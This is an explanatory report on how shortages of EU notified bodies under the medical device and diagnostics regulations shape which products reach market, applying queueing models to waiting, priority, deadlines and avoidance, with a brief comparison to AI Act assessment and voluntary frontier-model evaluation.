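# How Scarce Third-Party Assessment Decides Which AI Systems Reach Deployment

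## Third-party assessment and who must undergo it

Third-party assessment is a check of a product or the company behind it by a body that is neither the maker nor the buyer. Governments rely on it for products whose safety a buyer can't easily judge, such as lifts, implants and blood tests, and lately for some kinds of artificial intelligence. Often the maker may not sell the product until the assessor approves. So when assessors are few, the order in which they review products and the time they spend on each help determine what reaches the market.

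Medical devices in the EU are the best-measured example. A hypothetical but typical company of twelve people has finished a program that marks areas that look cancerous in scanned images of tissue samples, and a hospital wants it. Under the IVDR, the EU's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples taken from the body), the company may not sell the program, or supply it free in the course of business, until it has a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has approved to assess such products. According to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the EU's medical device rules, a new certificate covering both the company's procedures and its product takes 13 to 24 months in most cases, with about half of that time spent on the manufacturer's side. Throughout, the company has to pay twelve salaries without any income from the program.

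Many companies are like this one. In its proposal to revise the device rules, the European Commission (2025) counted more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. Around 90% are small or medium-sized, and most of those employ fewer than 50 people. Some have had trouble even starting an assessment. When the industry association MedTech Europe (2023) surveyed makers of diagnostics, a disproportionate number of the smaller ones still had no agreement with a notified body.

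### Self-certification and the notified body's work

Conformity assessment is the EU's term for showing that a product meets the law before it is sold. In the lightest form, self-certification, the maker writes the technical documentation, checks the product against the legal requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider reviews the file beforehand, although national authorities can inspect products once they are on sale. In the heavier form, a notified body has to agree before the maker can use the mark.

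Which form applies depends on the product's risk class. The IVDR has four, from A (lowest) to D (highest), and the maker's stated purpose for the product determines the class:

| Class | Examples | Must a notified body approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Specimen containers, laboratory instruments | No, except for the sterile aspects of sterile products |
| B | Home pregnancy tests, and anything that no other rule covers | Yes |
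| C | Cancer diagnosis, human genetic testing | Yes |
| D | Screening donated blood for infections | Yes |

Software that works independently of any other device is classified separately. The tissue program is in class C because it helps to diagnose cancer. If several rules fit a product, the highest class applies. The MDR, the regulation for other medical devices, classifies products from sticking plasters to pacemakers in a similar way.

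One of the two things a notified body examines is the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and testing its products and for following up problems after sale. Auditors read the procedures and then visit the premises to see whether staff follow them. At least one member of the audit team needs past experience of assessing the technology concerned, which matters a good deal when the technology is new and few people have assessed it.

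The other is the technical documentation, the file on the product itself. For the tissue program, the file has to show that the features it looks for are associated with cancer, that it detects them correctly, and that its results hold up in the kind of patients who will get the test. In class D, assessors examine the file for each device. Before certifying, they need only examine one representative device from each group of similar devices in class C, and one from each broader category in class B, though they must work through the rest while the certificate is valid. This sampling reduces the burden on a manufacturer with four hundred tests, but not on a company with only one.

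Someone who took no part in the assessment then reviews it and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate lasts at most five years. While it is valid, the notified body has to audit the company at least once a year, make occasional unannounced visits, and review significant changes to the product. Each certificate therefore commits some of the body's future staff time, and a body with many clients has to keep serving them while new applicants wait.

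### Who pays the assessor and who approves it

The manufacturer picks the notified body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The IVDR has several rules meant to contain this obvious conflict of interest. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees and keep their judgement free of financial pressure. Their advertising may not imply that they are quicker or less strict than their competitors.

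A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier refusal. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. The first also prevents a manufacturer from waiting in two queues and taking whichever moves faster.

The European Commission found that all notified bodies publish their fees, but most don't use the common template, which makes the fees difficult to compare. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) describes compliance costs as disproportionate and unevenly spread, with small firms and makers of niche devices particularly affected.

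A testing company can do this work only if it has been designated, meaning officially approved to assess particular types of product under a particular law. Notified bodies may be public or private, but public authorities always decide whether to designate them. Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator, describes the procedure in *Designation of notified bodies*. Authorities from three EU member states evaluate the applicant together, and a group made up of the Commission and the other member states gives final approval. The national authority then monitors the notified body by reviewing a sample of its past assessments, and it can suspend or withdraw the designation.

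Of the 1,149 refused applications in the European Commission's evaluation, 631 were for products outside the scope of the notified body's designation. According to the evaluation, there were 51 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR in October 2025. The twelve-person company therefore had at most 19 places to apply, and fewer if some of them weren't designated for its kind of software.

### Why the EU replaced its directives

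These rules recently replaced three EU directives that had governed medical devices since the 1990s. A directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly in all of them. Under the directives, notified bodies worked differently in different countries. National authorities and manufacturers told the Commission that assessors differed greatly in how deeply they examined clinical evidence and in whether they made unannounced inspections, and the notified bodies acknowledged the inconsistencies.

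In 2010 the French authorities established that a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had been making breast implants with industrial silicone. The notified body had approved them on the basis of medical-grade silicone. Thousands of women around the world suffered harm.

PIP had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the EU law in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). It held that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but that the directive gave them no general duty to inspect unannounced, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. They had to do more only if evidence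 pointed to a problem.

Whether such evidence existed is still in dispute. TÜV Rheinland's statement *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* reports that the court could not fully exclude the company's liability towards some plaintiffs, because there were signs that could have led the company to take further steps from September 2006. TÜV Rheinland contests the ruling.

PIP was the most notorious case, but certain metal hip joints and surgical meshes also harmed patients. The Commission attributed the hip and mesh cases partly to thin clinical data and weak supervision of notified bodies. EU lawmakers adopted the MDR and the IVDR in April 2017. The MDR has applied since May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic, and the IVDR since May 2022. Both allow extra time for products already on sale. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies that assess their products,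 but these bodies must now demand stronger evidence and work under closer supervision, and a larger share of diagnostics needs their approval. The regulations thus gave notified bodies more work and also made it harder to become one.

### Three kinds of gate

Most medical devices above the lowest class are legally required to have a certificate from an outside assessor called a notified body. With some exceptions, a new product cannot be sold without one. Everyone involved knows in advance that an outsider must approve the product, even if nobody can say when that will happen.

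The EU's 2024 AI Act requires a conformity assessment for every AI system it classes as high-risk, but only some of these assessments involve an outsider. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures as they stood before lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. For AI used in hiring, education or law enforcement, the provider generally does the assessment itself. For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider may do so only if it fully applies official technical standards; otherwise, a notified body generally has to do the assessment. AI that is part of an already regulated product follows that product's procedure.

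The tissue program, if it uses AI, belongs to the last of these groups. It counts as high-risk because the IVDR already requires a notified body to assess it. The AI requirements become part of that assessment, which adds to the same assessors' work. These requirements do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives December 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

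Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk systems. General-purpose models have their own chapter, with other duties. Outside testing of frontier models is still largely voluntary. External evaluators, which are private or governmental organisations outside the developer, test the models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. An external evaluator has no designation comparable to a notified body's, and it usually can't stop a release. It depends on the developer for access to the model and time to test it.

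The strictest assessment requirements do not necessarily apply to the most dangerous products. A company needs a certificate from an outside body before it can sell a new home pregnancy test in the EU, but not before it can sell one of the most capable AI models in the world there. This looks a bit odd, though it may be justified, since assessors have had decades to learn how to check pregnancy tests and only a few years to learn how to check frontier models.

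### Who passes when assessors are scarce

When there isn't enough assessment to go around, what rule decides who gets through, and does that rule have anything to do with risk?

A medical device's risk determines whether it needs a notified body and how many of the maker's files the assessors must examine, but it has much less effect on whose files they examine first. Under the IVDR, a notified body that receives an application must check whether it is complete, whether the product is in the right class, whether the body's designation covers the product, and whether the body has the staff. It can turn an applicant away for lack of staff, but these checks don't require it to take the most dangerous or most useful product first. The order therefore depends on other things, such as who applied early, who is already a client, and whose paperwork is in good shape. Some of these may correlate with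 safety. A company that can't assemble a complete file may well have a worse product, or it may just have no regulatory department.

Scarcity can also take two different forms, which a hypothetical example helps to distinguish. Suppose an assessor has 1,000 working days a year and a proper assessment takes 50. The assessor can handle 20 products a year, but 30 makers apply.

The assessor can give 20 products the full 50 days each and leave the other ten for next year. This is rationing by waiting, in which each product gets a full assessment but some get it late. If another 30 apply the following year, the line grows to 20. Or the assessor can take all 30 at once and spend about 33 days on each. This is rationing by depth. Everyone gets an answer on time, but the assessor shortens, narrows or leaves out some tests.

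When the law requires a certificate, a shortage of assessors tends to delay products, because they can't go on sale until the assessor has finished. If testing is voluntary and the developer has already set a launch date, the shortage tends to make testing less thorough instead, because it has to fit in the time before launch. However, an overloaded notified body can also read a file less carefully, and an AI developer can postpone a launch.

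Delays are easier to notice than shallow assessments. The twelve-person company knows how long it has been waiting, and it will complain to its industry association, which will run a survey. A shallow assessment can lead to the same certificate as a thorough one, and the applicant who got it has no reason to complain.

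## How a queue forms and how it selects

When assessors ration by waiting, the wait depends on how quickly files arrive, how quickly assessors can finish them, and how much both rates vary. With queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, we can calculate waiting times from these rates and work out fairly exactly how letting some applicants go first affects everyone else. The examples here use invented numbers, mostly for a notified body that can finish ten files a month.

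### Little's law

John Little's *A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (1961) proved that L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive per unit of time, and W is the average time each item spends there. If 8 files arrive at a notified body each month and each stays for six months, the body holds 48 files on average, provided that number is neither growing nor shrinking. Each month's arrivals will spend a total of 8 × 6 = 48 file-months with the body. When the number of files it holds is steady, those files must also accumulate 48 file-months each month, which takes 48 files.

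An outsider who knows that a body has 480 open files and takes in 40 a month can work out that a file stays open for 12 months on average, without seeing any individual records.

Little needed almost no assumptions about how arrivals are spread out, how long each job takes, how many people do the work or in what order they do it. The formula also holds separately for each priority class, but it requires the averages to be stable. If the body with 480 open files takes in 40 a month, finishes only 30 and handles them in order of arrival, its newest applicant faces a wait of 16 months.

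The other limitation is that λ includes only companies that join the queue. A company that the notified body refuses, or that never applies, has no waiting time, so a body that turns away half its applicants can truthfully report short waits.

### Why waits jump near full capacity

Little's law doesn't give the waiting time unless the number of files in the system is already known. For that we need a model of how the line forms. In the simplest one, files arrive at random, a single assessor handles them in order of arrival, and the time each one takes varies at random around an average. Write μ (mu) for the number of files the assessor can finish in a month. *The M/M/1 system*, a set of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, derives the average time in the system in a few lines:

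1. A new file finds L others ahead of it on average, and each needs 1/μ months. It then needs 1/μ months itself, so W = L/μ + 1/μ.
2. By Little's law L = λW, so W = λW/μ + 1/μ.
3. Solving for W gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

What matters is thus the gap between capacity and arrivals. With capacity for ten files a month, the formula gives:

| Files arriving per month | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number of files present |
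|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 months | 99 |

Going from 9.5 files to 9.9 is about 4% more work, and it makes the wait five times as long.

A queue can form even when the assessor can do more work than arrives, because nobody can save up an idle week and spend it in a busy one. Hassin and Haviv, in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, describe a queue as what a system must accept to keep the server busy to a given degree. A notified body that wants short waits has to pay some assessors to be idle some of the time, which is hard to justify to whoever pays the salaries.

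Individual waits also vary a lot around the average. In this model, about one file in seven takes more than twice the average time, and one in twenty takes more than three times the average. With 9.5 arrivals a month, the average wait is two months, but a company has a 5% chance of waiting more than six.

The steep rise near full capacity also applies to real notified bodies, but these exact levels do not. One assessor finishing ten files a month spends about three days on each, whereas a notified body has many teams working in parallel on files that each take months.

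### Uneven work and divided queues

The mathematician John Kingman showed in 1961 how much of the wait comes from variability. *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, lecture notes from the Technion in Israel, give the resulting approximation for the wait before an assessor starts on a file:

average wait ≈ average assessment time × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (Ca² + Cs²)/2

Here ρ (rho) is utilisation, Ca measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, and Cs measures how much assessment times vary. Ca and Cs are each a standard deviation divided by a mean, so they are 0 when there is no variation and 1 in the simple model above. The approximation is most accurate when the assessor is nearly always busy.

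At 95% utilisation with an average assessment time of 0.1 months, the simple model gives a wait of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 months. (The two months in the table include the assessment itself.) If assessment times become more uneven, so that Cs is 2, the wait rises to 4.75 months, although the assessor is no busier. If both arrivals and assessments are half as irregular as in the simple model, the wait falls to about two weeks. A regulator can therefore shorten the line without hiring anyone, by spreading out applications or by getting manufacturers to submit files in a uniform format. A common deadline lengthens the line because it bunches applications together.

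Splitting one queue into several also lengthens the wait. Suppose ten specialists each need a month per file on average, and nine files arrive each month. If every specialist can take every file, the multi-server version of the formula gives an average wait of about 20 days. If each file suits only one specialist, there are ten separate queues, each specialist is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait is nine months. The staff and workload are the same in both cases, but with separate queues one specialist can be idle while another has a backlog. Notified bodies are somewhere between these extremes, because designation limits which products a body may assess and the audit rules require experience with the technology. The total number of notified bodies, or even of assessors, can therefore look adequate while one type of product has a very long queue.

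### Who goes first

So far the assessor has taken files in order of arrival. Cobham, in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954), worked out the average wait when a unit's place depends on its priority instead. His example was urgent messages overtaking routine ones on a crowded communication channel. A unit in such a line can move backwards, because units with higher priority may arrive after it.

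Suppose half the files at the notified body have priority and half are ordinary. The assessor finishes the current file, then takes a priority file if there is one. In his lecture notes *Priority queues*, Virtamo derives the wait for each type of file from R, the average time a new arrival waits for the assessor to finish the current file. At 95% utilisation, R is 0.095 months.

A priority file waits for the assessor to finish the file in progress and any priority files ahead of it. Its average wait is R/(1 − ρ₁), where R is the average time left on any file in progress and ρ₁ is the share of the assessor's time that priority files take up. Here R is 0.095 months and ρ₁ is 0.475, so the wait is 0.095/0.525, or about 0.18 months. An ordinary file waits for everything ahead of it and for every priority file that arrives in the meantime. Its average wait is R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the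 share of the assessor's time that all files take up, here 0.95. That gives 0.095/(0.525 × 0.05), or about 3.6 months. The average over all files is still 1.9 months.

The same calculation at other levels of utilisation gives:

| Utilisation | Wait with no priorities | Priority files | Ordinary files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4 months | 0.13 months | 0.67 months |
| 95% | 1.9 months | 0.18 months | 3.6 months |
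| 99% | 9.9 months | 0.20 months | 19.6 months |

The priority column barely changes because nearly all of the extra waiting caused by the shortage falls on applicants without priority. When regulators ask manufacturers how the system is working, a long-standing client and a newcomer at the same body could therefore honestly give completely different answers.

A notified body may put the yearly audits it owes existing clients ahead of new applications, even without a policy of favouring anyone, because the audits have due dates and new applications generally don't.

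Virtamo also describes a conservation law from Leonard Kleinrock, another queueing theorist. Reordering the classes can't change the sum of their average waits when each wait is weighted by the class's share of the assessor's time. Making one class wait less therefore always makes another wait more. When all classes take equally long to assess, the overall average wait doesn't change either.

When some files are quicker to assess than others, the order affects the plain average wait. *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* applied Cobham's results to a repair shop that takes the shortest jobs first. Suppose half the notified body's files take 0.05 months on average and half take 0.15, with utilisation at 95%. The average wait is 2.4 months in order of arrival, 1.6 months if quick files go first and 4.3 months if slow ones do. A body that wants to report a low average wait, or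 a high number of certificates, therefore has good reason to start with the quick files. With that order, the slow files wait 3.1 months and the quick ones less than a week. Slow files will often be the novel ones, since there is no earlier assessment to copy from.

The outcome is harsher if more work arrives than the assessor can do. Suppose six priority files and six ordinary ones arrive each month, and the assessor can still complete only ten. The assessor finishes all the priority files within a couple of weeks on average and has time left for four ordinary ones. As long as this continues, the backlog of ordinary files grows by two a month and their average wait rises without limit.

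### When everyone has to pass by a certain date

These formulas describe queues that run indefinitely. A change in the law instead sends a fixed set of existing products through assessment once, by a deadline. Bet, van der Hofstad and van Leeuwaarden study such queues in *Heavy-traffic analysis through uniform acceleration of queues with diminishing populations* (2014), where a limited number of customers each need service only once. As customers join, fewer are left who still could.

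Suppose 12,000 products need certificates within 36 months, and all notified bodies together can complete 200 assessments a month. Even at full capacity throughout, they can complete only 7,200 in time, leaving 4,800 products unassessed. If no files arrive during the first 18 months, they can complete only 3,600, leaving 8,400 unassessed. To finish on time after such a start, they would have to complete about 667 assessments a month, more than three times their capacity.

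The order of assessment then determines which products miss the deadline. Suppose half the products take half the average time to assess and the other half take one and a half times the average. If the bodies work steadily from the first day and take the quick ones first, they finish all 6,000 of these and 2,800 of the slow ones. Only 3,200 products miss the deadline instead of 4,800, but all of them are slow to assess. This order produces more certificates, though a hospital that relies on an unusual device may not benefit.

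Manufacturers apply late, even though this worsens the shortage, because applying early means paying the fee sooner for little gain while the old approval is still valid. But early applicants also face a shorter line. Hassin and Haviv distinguish situations in which it is better to avoid the crowd from those in which it is better to follow it, and a deadline can create either. If the deadline is firm, a manufacturer that expects others to apply late is better off applying early. If lawmakers are likely to extend the deadline when thousands of products would otherwise disappear, a manufacturer that expects others to apply late is better off doing the same. More than one stable outcome is then possible, including one in which almost everyone applies late and lawmakers extend the deadline.

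An extension also has to be long enough to clear the backlog. At 200 assessments a month, the notified bodies need 24 more months for the 4,800 products left over if no new applications arrive, but usually some do. Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, in *On the settling time of the congested GI/G/1 queue* (1990), show that a large initial backlog of N takes roughly N/(μ − λ) to clear, where μ is the rate of service and λ the rate of arrival. If 150 new applications arrive each month, only 50 assessments a month are left for the backlog, which then takes 96 months to clear. Increasing capacity by a quarter, to 250, cuts this to 48. A fairly modest hiring programme can thus shorten the wait by much more than the programme's size suggests, because all the added capacity goes to the old files.

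For the same reason, long-run averages are a poor guide to the first years of a new regime. Odoni and Roth found in *An Empirical Investigation of the Transient Behavior of Stationary Queueing Systems* (1983) that the early length of a line depends strongly on its starting length. Blanc and van Doorn give a formula in *Relaxation times for queueing systems* (1984) for how quickly this effect fades. For the notified body that can finish ten files a month, this settling time is about 9 months with 8 arrivals a month, 156 months with 9.5, and 3,980 months with 9.9. The formula tends to overstate the time needed, but a three-year transition is still far too short for the ten-month average for 9.9 arrivals to appear. Waits will be shorter than the long-run formula gives if the body starts with no backlog, and longer if it starts with a large one.

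### Joining the line or leaving it

All of this assumes that applicants wait however long it takes. In Naor's *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969), each arriving customer instead sees the line, knows the reward for service and the cost of each unit of waiting time, and joins only if the reward is at least as large as the expected cost. Yechiali's *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* (1971) extended the model to less random arrivals and again found that the best rule is to join only if the line is no longer than a certain length.

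For a manufacturer the decision looks a little different, because one that stays away from the assessor may sell the product anyway. It then saves the fee and the lost sales but risks a penalty. It avoids assessment when

fee + (monthly lost sales × months of waiting) > expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose assessment has a fee of €100,000, waiting loses the company €50,000 a month in sales, and skipping assessment carries a 25% chance of a €2 million loss, for an expected penalty of €500,000. Assessment costs €400,000 in total if the wait is six months, so the company joins the queue, but €700,000 if the wait is twelve months, so it leaves. The break-even point is eight months. A company that would rather withdraw its product or sell it elsewhere than break the law compares the cost of assessment with the profit it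 would give up instead of the penalty.

Companies often don't know how long the queue is when they apply, and this affects who stays in it. Suppose a company expects to wait six months, then learns after six months that it must wait six more. It can't recover the fee or the sales it has already lost, so it weighs only the €300,000 that the remaining wait will cost. It stays, though it would not have applied had it known the full wait. Publishing accurate waiting times would be fairer to such companies, but some of them would then not seek assessment.

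Naor noticed that a line customers can decline to join never grows without limit, even if far more of them arrive than the server can handle. If all companies had the numbers above and could see the line, the expected wait would never go much beyond eight months. Doubling demand would mostly lead more companies to leave, so a regulator who looked only at waiting times would wrongly conclude that the shortage had stopped getting worse.

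He also found that self-interested customers make the line too long, since each considers their own wait but not the delay they cause for those behind them. In one of his cases, customers join until ten are in the system, but their total gain would be greatest with a limit of four. A toll can correct this, although an operator seeking to maximise revenue will set it too high. Hilderbrand and Edelson, in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* (1975), showed that when customers differ in how much they mind waiting, the revenue-maximising toll can be too high, too low or about right.

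Naor's model assumes that a customer who doesn't join the queue goes home without affecting anyone else. But a manufacturer that doesn't join may be selling an unassessed implant, and Naor's calculation of the public good leaves out the patients who bear the risk. His result therefore doesn't show that notified bodies should charge more until the queue is short.

### Are the products that leave more dangerous?

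It is tempting to assume so. Naor's model can't settle the matter, because it gives all customers the same rewards and costs. Once companies differ, the answer depends on how they differ. Suppose three companies each face a twelve-month wait, so that assessment costs €700,000, and each would lose €3 million if caught selling without a certificate:

| Company | Product | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Decision |
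|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe, sold openly | 10% | €300,000 | Leaves |
| B | Dangerous, sold openly | 60% | €1.8 million | Joins |
| C | Dangerous, sold online from abroad | 5% | €150,000 | Leaves |

Company A leaves the queue because its product hardly ever hurts anyone, so the authorities have little reason to look at it. Company B stays because its product causes injuries, which attract inspectors, and it would rather have the certificate when they come. Company C's product is just as dangerous as B's, but C leaves because inspectors will have trouble finding the seller, let alone collecting a fine. Unassessed products will be safer on average than those in the queue if most of the companies that leave are like A, and more dangerous if most are like C.

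A company that expects to fail the assessment gains less from joining the queue, which tends to keep bad products out. But the wait may also push out good products. A company that loses €100,000 a month reaches its break-even point after four months instead of eight, and its sales may be high because its product is good. Only evidence about the products, such as injury reports or laboratory tests of products bought in shops, can show which effect is larger.

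### Predictions to test

The models do make some predictions that records of real assessments could contradict:

1. *Incumbents.* Existing clients wait less than newcomers with similar products, and the gap widens as assessors get busier. If newcomers wait longer only because their files are worse, the gap should stay about the same when the workload changes.
2. *Newcomers.* Much of the shortage they face shows up as refusals and as companies without any agreement with an assessor. Average waiting times for accepted applications will therefore understate it.
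3. *Novel products.* Within a single risk class, products that use unfamiliar technology wait longer than familiar ones, because their files take more time and fewer people can assess them. The difference should remain when one compares companies of the same size.
4. *Late applications.* Files bunch up before a deadline. An extension that sets no earlier date for applying moves the bunch to the new deadline and leaves assessors underused in the meantime.
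5. *Avoidance.* More companies avoid assessment when waits lengthen, and fewer do when enforcement becomes stricter. Avoidance should be most common where a month's delay costs a lot and inspectors rarely look. The models don't predict whether the products involved cause more injuries than certified ones.

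## How Europe's notified bodies built and lost capacity

Europe's notified bodies took years to build the capacity that the queueing formulas treat as a given. They had to qualify again under the MDR and IVDR and hire and train assessors, while old certificates expired and many diagnostics needed outside approval for the first time. By 2025 many bodies had more assessors than work and some were laying people off, although much of the work of replacing old certificates remained.

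### Becoming a notified body

A testing company that had certified pacemakers for decades under the old directives could not simply carry on under the MDR. It had to apply for a new designation, and for another under the IVDR if it also wanted to assess diagnostics. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The company applies to the authority in its own country and lists the types of product it wants to assess.
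2. The authority checks the application and writes a preliminary report.
3. A joint team of experts from the Commission and other member states studies the file and inspects the company together with the national authority.
4. The inspectors list whatever falls short of the law, and the company submits a plan to correct it.
5. The national authority checks the corrections on site, and the joint team gives its opinion on them.
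6. After hearing the other member states, the national authority decides. The designation takes effect the day after its publication in the Commission's database.

The European Commission's 2025 evaluation found that this process has taken an average of 1,041 days for the MDR and 1,166 for the IVDR. Checking corrections is the slowest step, taking a median of 245 days for the MDR and 194 for the IVDR. Another 197 and 134 days, respectively, pass between the joint team's opinion and the national decision. The applicant and its national authority are responsible for both delays, so a bigger joint team would hardly have helped.

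At the average pace, a company had to apply by July 2018, only fifteen months after lawmakers adopted the MDR, to be designated by the time the regulation took effect in May 2021. The most recent newcomers waited less, but still about two years: 745 days for the MDR and 686 for the IVDR.

The number of designated bodies therefore grew slowly, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), an annual survey by the notified bodies' European association:

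| Year | Bodies with an MDR designation | Bodies with an IVDR designation |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 4 |
| 2021 | 25 | 6 |
| 2022 | 36 | 7 |
| 2023 | 42 | 12 |
| 2024 | 50 | 13 |
| 2025 | 52 | 19 |

When the MDR took effect, manufacturers had at most half as many notified bodies to choose from as they do today. Makers of diagnostics started with six or seven in 2022.

By October 2025, only six of the 51 MDR bodies and two of the 19 IVDR bodies had not held a designation under the directives. Citeline's *More EU Notified Bodies Bite The Dust* reported around the time the regulations came in that the number of bodies designated under the directives had been falling.

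The number of bodies is also a poor measure of capacity, because most are small. Of the 41 bodies in the Team-NB survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new regulations by the end of 2025, 33 had issued fewer than 300, and the median was 68.

### Gaps in coverage

A designation consists of codes, each for a type of device or technology. Notified bodies obtained 92% of the medical device codes they applied for and 97% of the diagnostic ones, but the European Commission found that few bodies hold the codes for highly complex products, such as implants with their own power source. A body that wants to add codes later must repeat the whole designation procedure, and only three of nine such requests had completed it.

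Citeline's *Notified Body Spare Capacity Is A Moving Target And Difficult To Pinpoint* reported that spare capacity depends on the code, which is another example of the problem of divided queues.

Some products also need a second outside assessor. If a device contains a drug, the notified body has to consult a medicines authority before issuing a certificate. The best figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), for which researchers survey all notified bodies several times a year on the Commission's behalf. By 28 February 2026, the bodies had received 1,175 applications for devices containing a drug and issued 387 certificates, about one for every three applications, compared with more than one for every two across all devices. For devices made of substances that the patient absorbs, they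 had received 162 applications and issued no certificates.

Class D diagnostics have a similar extra step, because an EU reference laboratory may have to verify how well the test performs. Adding notified bodies would not speed up this step. The first laboratories began this work in October 2024. Since then, manufacturers have applied for certificates for 357 devices in the categories the laboratories cover, and the laboratories have scheduled or completed verification for 81.

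### Hiring and training

A notified body with the right codes still needs trained staff. Team-NB (2026) says training a staff member takes 12 to 18 months. A body that starts hiring when its waiting times get long will therefore see little benefit for at least a year, while its experienced assessors spend some of their time teaching.

The association's members employed 2,278 full-time-equivalent assessment staff in 2021 and 3,631 in 2024, an increase of 59%. Some of this growth reflects new members joining the survey. But in RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR IVDR revision*, Françoise Schlemmer of Team-NB also said that staff had grown steadily by about 10% a year since 2017 and that the number of auditors had doubled over that period.

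By December 2025, the 53 notified bodies had 4,897 full-time equivalents doing assessments, including contractors, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. They had 13,619 clients under the MDR and 1,380 under the IVDR, or about three clients per assessor. That ratio understates the workload, because yearly audits take up part of the assessors' time and one assessment can occupy several specialists.

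### Why demand jumped

Every manufacturer that wanted to keep selling a medical device certified under the old directives needed a new certificate under the MDR. In May 2024, more than 25,000 of the old certificates were still due to expire, according to Sabina Hoekstra-van den Bosch of the notified body TÜV SÜD (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach*). Renewals are normally spread over the years, but the change of law gave them all a common end date and required each new file to contain stronger evidence than the one it replaced.

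For diagnostics, most of the demand for assessment was new. When the Commission proposed a longer transition in 2021, it estimated that notified bodies had checked about 8% of diagnostics under the old directive and would check about 80% under the IVDR. Most diagnostics manufacturers had always certified their own tests, so they had no notified body and had never prepared a file for one. At first, only a handful of bodies were available to them.

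The MDR expanded coverage less dramatically. It raised the risk class of much medical software and covers some products with no medical purpose, such as dermal fillers.

Applications also came in bunches, as the queueing models predict when everyone faces the same deadline. Notified bodies received about 5,560 MDR applications between February and June 2024, a period that included a cut-off date in May, and about 2,050 in the following four months.

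### How long is the queue?

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's twentieth survey gives these totals from the first designations up to 28 February 2026. The last two rows follow from its figures:

| | MDR | IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 32,898 | 3,418 |
| Certificates | 18,010 | 2,318 |
| Applications minus certificates | 14,888 | 1,100 |
| Certificates added in the last 12 months | 5,833 | 828 |
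| Time to issue that many certificates at this rate | 31 months | 16 months |

The third row is easily mistaken for the queue. Al-Faruque, for example, described an MDR gap of nearly 10,000 in an earlier Team-NB survey as that many products awaiting certification.

If 14,888 MDR files were really waiting and 5,833 left each year, a file would take about two and a half years by Little's law. But notified bodies report much shorter times. For a new certificate covering both the company's procedures and its product, 51% said 13 to 18 months, 31% said 19 to 24 months and 10% said more than two years. For a certificate covering only the procedures, 62% said 13 to 18 months and 30% said 6 to 12 months.

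So either the queue is much shorter than the gap or files take longer than the notified bodies say, and both explanations are plausible.

Much of the gap is not a backlog of waiting applications. Of the 32,898 applications, 9,724 were for changes to existing certificates. Excluding them leaves 23,174 and reduces the gap to about 5,200. That figure is too low, because a change can also lead to a reissued certificate, and the notified bodies counted only about 9,700 of their certificates as first-time ones. Subtracting only those from the 23,174 leaves about 13,500. The right number is probably between these two figures, minus the 989 refused applications and those that manufacturers withdrew, which nobody has counted separately.

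Subtracting certificates from applications can also understate the backlog, because a single application can lead to several certificates, such as one for the procedures and one for the product. If ten manufacturers apply and five of them receive two certificates each, the difference is zero, although five manufacturers are still waiting.

Several notified bodies also changed how they count in the latest surveys, which distorts the result. The running total of MDR applications fell by 209 between October 2025 and February 2026, which couldn't have happened if the counting method had stayed the same. The total of certificates rose by only 503 in those four months, after rising by more than 2,600 in each of the two previous four-month periods. At the earlier pace, the bodies would issue 14,888 certificates in about 22 months instead of 31.

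The reported times are probably too low. They describe only files that reached a certificate, so a file that has been stuck for three years is left out of the average. They are also mostly estimates, since only 17 of the 53 bodies told the Austrian National Public Health Institute that they had a monitoring system that could provide data on certification timelines. Each body gives one answer, so a body with a dozen certificates counts as much as one with a thousand.

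If certification typically takes roughly 13 to 18 months, 5,833 certificates a year imply between 6,300 and 8,750 in progress. That is about half of the apparent gap, though the estimate is very uncertain. A direct count of open files would settle the matter, but the published results don't include one.

For diagnostics, Little's law gives an estimate of 16 months, which is within the 13 to 18 months that most IVDR bodies report. The agreement may be partly luck, since the IVDR totals have the same counting problems. Little's law also assumes a steady queue, but in the year to February 2026 the bodies received 1,023 applications and issued 828 certificates.

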